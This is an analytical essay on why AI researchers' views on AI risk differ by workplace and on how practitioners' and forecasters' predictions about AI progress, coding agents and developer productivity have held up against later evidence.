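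Most of the company researchers thought the path to automating their own work was fairly clear. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and those with little concern about the risk were mostly academics. One former company researcher attributed the divide to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", including seeing earlier objections turn out to be false. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and visible.

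This is the best of these studies on access to frontier models, but it is small and was not meant to be representative. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview, and ten of them came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The interviewees also mentioned several explanations for the divide besides experience.

### Why opinions and jobs go together

Some interviewees said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the frontier companies. Choices like these can create large differences in opinion between workplaces even if nobody learns anything on the job. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new graduates are worried about AI catastrophe, and that nobody changes their mind after graduating. If half of the worried graduates and 2% of the rest take safety jobs, the safety teams will have 100 worried people and 16 unworried ones. A survey would then find that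 86% of the safety staff were worried, compared with 11% of the other graduates.

Selection continues after hiring. Unworried engineers have little reason to leave product work, while worried ones may move to a safety team or resign, as Jacob Coxon did. A survey of a company's current staff leaves out those who resigned, so it could understate how much the work worried people.

Survey participants select themselves too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's answers to a slightly altered version of Grace's question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. The wording and the date account for some of the difference, but a large part probably comes from who chose to attend. Similarly, Grace's respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human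 machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Grace's team point out that thinking about a subject may improve people's predictions, but people may also think about it because it already worries them.

Selection into safety teams doesn't show that the worried people are wrong, because someone might join after being convinced by a sound argument. An outsider should examine that argument and not count the person's presence on the team as further evidence for it.

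Colleagues can also shape what people think. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed generally said their colleagues held similar views. Staff at frontier companies regularly discussed self-improving AI and said their leaders encouraged them to. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism. One professor said, "If you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." Either culture could make people conform, but along with their opinions, colleagues also pass on facts, such as what a model failed to do two years ago and does easily now.

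Career pressures on what researchers say about AI differ between academia and AI companies. One researcher told the interviewers that an academic who talked about an intelligence explosion risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned fear of losing funding. Sceptical interviewees said that AI companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do because they answer to investors. If that pressure affects employees, it should make them more impressed by AI, but not necessarily more afraid of it.

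Employees may also have reasons to hide their fears. In a survey by the marketing firm Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing shares in the company. This is weak evidence of hidden fears about catastrophic risk, because the question also covered concerns about a product's accuracy or abilities. The July statement on AI's pace gives a better hint. By 28 July, 267 of its 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, had signed anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list.

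All these explanations could be partly true. Selection is the most likely main cause of the gap between safety researchers and everyone else, because people rarely apply for a safety fellowship unless they already care about the subject. The former company researcher's account of watching objections fail is harder to explain away, because a person could learn that only by being there. But it mainly supports expecting fast progress, and people may have already had views on whether fast progress is dangerous when they took the job.

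### How to separate experience from selection

Researchers could separate these causes by following the same people over time, starting before they get access to a strong model or join an AI company. The possible explanations predict different changes:

| Main cause | Before the job or access | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who will take the job already differ from those who won't | Their views change little |
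| Experience with the models | The groups are similar | Views change after access, even without a new job |
| Colleagues | The groups are similar | Views move towards the team's, even among staff without access |
| Pay and career | The groups are similar | Public statements change more than anonymous answers |

A before-and-after comparison is not enough by itself, because news about AI changes everyone's opinions. The study would also need people who are still waiting for access:

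effect of access = (change among people with access) − (change among people waiting)

Suppose the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 16% among people who get a new model, and from 10% to 13% among people still waiting for it. Access would account for three of the six percentage points, and the other three would come from whatever both groups had read or heard. Researchers should choose at random who gets access first, because otherwise the keenest people would probably go first, as Nathan Labenz did with GPT-4.

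AI companies could do this fairly cheaply, since they already release new models to some staff and customers before others. If answers varied as much as those of Grace's respondents, which had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, a study that asked people only once, after access, would need roughly 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Asking everyone before access as well would reduce that number, because much of the variation comes from lasting differences between people.

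Inside a company, people waiting for access to the model would hear about it from colleagues who already had it, so the effect of access would look smaller than it is. Outside researchers would be better participants because they could use the model without joining the company or depending on it for pay. A university could store the answers where no employer would see them and keep contacting participants who changed jobs.

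The study should record how many hours each person used the model and for what, since repairing its mistakes may leave a different impression from giving it open-ended research. It should also have separate questions on what the model can do, how fast AI will improve, and how likely a catastrophe is. If access changed only the first two answers, then people would be learning about AI's abilities from close use, but their alarm would have to come from something other than that use.

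A clear effect would show that access changes people's minds, but not that it makes their judgments more accurate. A charming model might frighten or reassure people for bad reasons. The researchers could also ask both groups for predictions that can be checked within months, such as which tasks the next model will complete and how often it will break its instructions. If the people with access predicted better than those still waiting for it, that would be good evidence that using the model had taught them something.

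## How practitioners' impressions of AI have held up

Practitioners have made public claims about AI for years, and many are now old enough to check against what followed. In the best-documented cases, practitioners described AI's failures accurately but overestimated how long those failures would last. They were less accurate about how AI affected the speed of their own work.

### Translation, pronouns and dishes

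In 2015, Andrew Ng observed that machines translated far worse than people despite being trained on far more text than a person reads, and he inferred that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

The observation went out of date within a few years. In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched human translators on a set of Chinese news sentences. Other researchers soon found that people still preferred the human translations when they read whole articles, so it is hard to say which year machines caught up. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called a translation program relatively trivial to build.

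Ng's inference is harder to judge. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so researchers did need an idea that he didn't have in 2015. He was right if he meant an idea of that kind, but if he meant a method that learns from as little text as a person does, machines learned to translate without one. He also gave no date. When Splinter's reporter asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, he replied about algorithms, and the reporter pointed out that this didn't answer the question.

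Two panellists told Yudkowsky what they thought nobody could achieve within two years. One chose Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", it means the suitcase. Programs were getting 50–60% right, when guessing would get about half. The panellist felt "quite confident" that they would not reach 80% or 90% in two years, "regardless of the techniques people use".

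*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* says that a paper reporting up to 70% appeared within months. The panellist's prediction held for the full two years, which ended around the start of 2019. Programs reached about 90% later that year, so anyone who had taken the prediction as a sign of a lasting barrier was soon wrong.

The other answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. That prediction also held for its two years, and it has stayed true of ordinary household robots for much longer. Companies have since filmed robots handling dishes, but Brooks's objection to rehearsed routines applies to these films. It is hard to judge whether robots have now met the challenge because the panellist didn't specify the kitchen, the speed, or the number of loads in a row.

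The panellists were right to be confident that neither feat would be achieved within the two years Yudkowsky asked about. But one was achieved almost immediately afterwards, while the other was still giving engineers trouble years later. The panellists' sense of difficulty gave little clue to which feat would take longer.

### Karpathy's reversal

Andrej Karpathy explained his opinion of AI agents in public several times within a few months. In October 2025 Karpathy, who had led AI at Tesla after co-founding OpenAI, said in a podcast interview that agents "just don't work" and that it would take about a decade to work through their problems. Fortune (2025) reported these remarks to readers worried about their jobs. When the host, Patel, asked why he had called this the decade of agents, Karpathy said he was reacting to people who called it the year of agents, because he thought they were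 promising too much.

Andrej Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes him saying that agents lacked intelligence, could not operate a computer properly, and had no continual learning, so they couldn't remember what a user told them. Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, agreed that no such substitute for a person would arrive in 2025, but he thought that coding agents that were really good at running tools in a loop already had.

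Karpathy's low opinion came partly from trying coding agents on nanochat, his own compact program for training a chatbot. He found them unhelpful on balance. They were good at boilerplate, the standard code that appears all over the internet, but his program was deliberately unusual, and they kept misinterpreting it by defaulting to the common way of doing things.

Within two months Karpathy was working differently. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left 20% to agents, then reversed those proportions in December. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in roughly two decades of programming. In a February 2026 post, reproduced by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

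The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports Karpathy's example of a dashboard for analysing video. He described the job in plain English, and an agent delivered a finished program after 30 minutes, solving problems along the way. He said this would have taken him a whole weekend three months earlier.

He still saw mistakes, but they were no longer syntax errors. The agents would make a false assumption and keep building on it, or write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He told anyone whose code mattered to "watch them like a hawk", and said that agents still needed people for direction, judgement and taste.

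### A threshold or the latest release

One explanation is that Karpathy, a skilled observer, noticed a real change within weeks. He had used agents on demanding work before and after it, and he could describe how their mistakes had changed. Excitement alone probably wouldn't have produced such a specific list. Other experienced programmers noticed the same change. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates it to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades. Fowler also quotes Willison, who describes slight improvements that tip models across "an invisible capability line" and suddenly let them solve many harder problems.

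Simple arithmetic shows how a slight improvement could feel like that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong:

chance of finishing = (chance of getting each step right)¹⁰⁰

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 13% of 100-step jobs. At 99.5% per step, it finishes about 61%. A programmer would give up on the first agent and start to rely on the second, although accuracy per step rose by only 1.5 percentage points. This is only a rough sketch, because real agents can catch some of their own mistakes.

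The agreement among programmers is weaker evidence than it looks because they read one another's posts. Fowler also points out that the Christmas break gave previously busy people a couple of weeks to try the new models, so the change may have seemed more sudden because so many people tried them at once. Willison had thought that coding agents were working in October. Perhaps they became useful for ordinary code some time before they could handle code as unusual as Karpathy's.

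A less flattering explanation is that Karpathy's view followed the latest release. He predicted a decade of work after a bad experience, then announced a new era after a good one. The recency effect would produce this pattern in anyone who forecasts by projecting the present forward.

Both explanations can be true. Karpathy seems to have judged the tools he had accurately both times, at least for his kind of work, but predicted the next few months poorly. Opus 4.5, one of the models that changed his mind, came out the month after the interview.

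In his defence, he said that fixing all the problems on his list would take a decade, which left room for coding to improve first. Some of the problems remain. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tests of work that requires judgment, which METR published in November 2026. When METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Claude Opus 5.5 had beaten human experts at choosing AI experiments, where results come back quickly.

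Anyone who came away from Karpathy's interview expecting ten years of poor coding agents was wrong almost immediately, though ten years may still be right for an agent that could take over a colleague's whole job. Karpathy could have avoided the confusion by giving a separate date for each problem on his list.

### Developers who felt faster

Karpathy could see that his dashboard worked, but practitioners find it much harder to judge how much time AI saves them, even just after using it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found this in a randomized trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

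They recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed on that task. When it was, the developers mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models in early 2025. The researchers measured

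effect of AI = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

after adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each task to be.

| Source of the figure | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
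| Measured result | +19% |

A task that took an hour without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with it, while the developers would have believed it took about 48. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even the low end is a slowdown.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They were skilled at this judgment but got the direction wrong on another that seems closely related, which is an example of fractionated expertise. The feedback they received may explain this, because a developer finds out how long a task took but never how long the same task would have taken the other way.

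Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown, but they had too few developers to separate them reliably. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well, and they said the AI did not use their tacit knowledge of the project. Some found the work easier with AI, which might be why it felt quicker.

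The developers in the trial worked on large, old projects that they knew well. Becker and colleagues cautioned that AI could still speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon speed up these same developers.

That may have happened within months. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. The intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

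Another problem with the second experiment was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks in case the coin toss ruled out AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. METR thinks AI would have helped most with the missing people and tasks, so the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates. That reasoning relies partly on developers' beliefs about how much time AI saves them, which were badly wrong in the first trial. But a belief that was false in the spring could have been roughly true by the end of the year, even if developers had not become better at judging the time saved.

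In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, by a factor of 1.4 to 2 depending on the question's wording. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for quick tasks that are not very important. Respondents estimated that in March 2025, when the first trial was under way, AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3.

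METR examined some of the public work of two respondents who reported gains of ten times or more on several questions, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects that they had learned caution from the first trial, but accepts that they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the survey may have attracted those with the strongest opinions.

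METR's latest approach compares people using different AI models, so no one has to give up AI. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot shows how to measure the difference between two models without asking users which one feels faster, though it can't show how either group would have done without AI.

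Outside evidence also gives some support to the AI company employees who said in 2026 that AI was accelerating their research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation in which METR examined data and interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests), and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

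### Which groups forecast best

One person's mistakes may be bad luck, so it helps to compare the forecasts of whole groups. Todd (2026) did this in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, using about 18 months of predictions, including his own. He concluded that the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

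| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Models reached this in April 2026 |
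| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about both test scores than most forecasters, so their errors were even larger than his.

AI researchers' most striking mistake was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take several years to validate the result formally. An unreleased version of Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of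 Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he misjudged the shape of the trend. On an exponential curve, a score that has just doubled from 2% to 4% reaches 8% at the next equal step, but he had unconsciously expected it to rise by another two points. He was also unsure whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last, so he guessed halfway between the faster and slower trends. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected these errors at the end of 2025.

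The company leaders' better record could come from access, since they see new models before anyone else does. But they also benefit from predicting rapid progress whatever they see, and during a period of rapid progress such predictions can turn out right without any special insight. Prominent insiders did worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as wrong, including Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year.

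The ledger deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, and five are too few to score anyone reliably. Its verdicts can also be consistent with Todd's view. He suggests that anything company leaders promised within six months was likely to take six to 18 months. Amodei missed his date, but Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code by May 2026. Hinton's case is a reason to distrust anyone's general sense of how fast AI is progressing. He overestimated AI in radiology and, until PaLM explained his joke, underestimated it in conversation.

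Forecasts of AI's economic effects have held up better than forecasts of its abilities. Todd and most others expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. People such as Brooks, who have seen how slowly machines move from the laboratory into daily life, had good reason to expect this.

A tournament that began in 2022 gives a cleaner comparison, because participants answered a fixed set of questions before ChatGPT's success changed expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Four were about AI performance on tests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, experts had given a 24.6% chance to what happened, and superforecasters had given it 9.7%. Experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of winning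 a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

Experts therefore did better on AI, though they were still surprised. It is less clear that they did better because they knew more about AI. Climate experts had also expected more from climate technology than superforecasters did, but this made them less accurate. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. People in both fields may tend to expect rapid progress in the technology they work on. If so, AI experts did better because they were optimistic about a field that happened to advance quickly. The four AI questions can't settle this, because a single unexpected improvement in language models affected all of them.

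Across all the subjects in the tournament, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the formula either. An organisation that wants to know what AI will do next year would therefore do well to start from the published trend and then ask its engineers for specific reasons to depart from it.

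### Forecasts of catastrophe

None of these results measures whether anyone is right about catastrophe. METR timed programming tasks, and Todd mainly scored test results and revenue. A person can predict every new ability and still be wrong about what goals the systems will have. Some GPT-4 testers, for example, were right about its skills but could not settle how dangerous its successors would be.

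The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term fears to trust. They asked participants about risks to humanity by 2100 and compared the answers with each person's accuracy on the 38 questions. The correlations were all close to zero, so better forecasters were not consistently more or less worried. More questions will have answers in 2030. One of them, also mainly about AI's abilities, is whether AGI will exist by then, to which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

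Ng said in 2015 that dangerous AI was so far away that he did not know how to work on it. People who expected a long wait have been badly surprised several times since. Those surprises weaken the case for waiting to work on the danger, but they do not make it more likely that a powerful system would want to harm people.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence about who is right. If the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade were 10%, slightly below Evan Hubinger's estimate, and spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of getting through the first year would be about 99%, compared with almost 100% if Ng is right. The chance of getting through the first five years would still be about 95%. If the danger comes mostly from systems that nobody has built yet, the early years would be safer still, and getting through them would be even weaker evidence.
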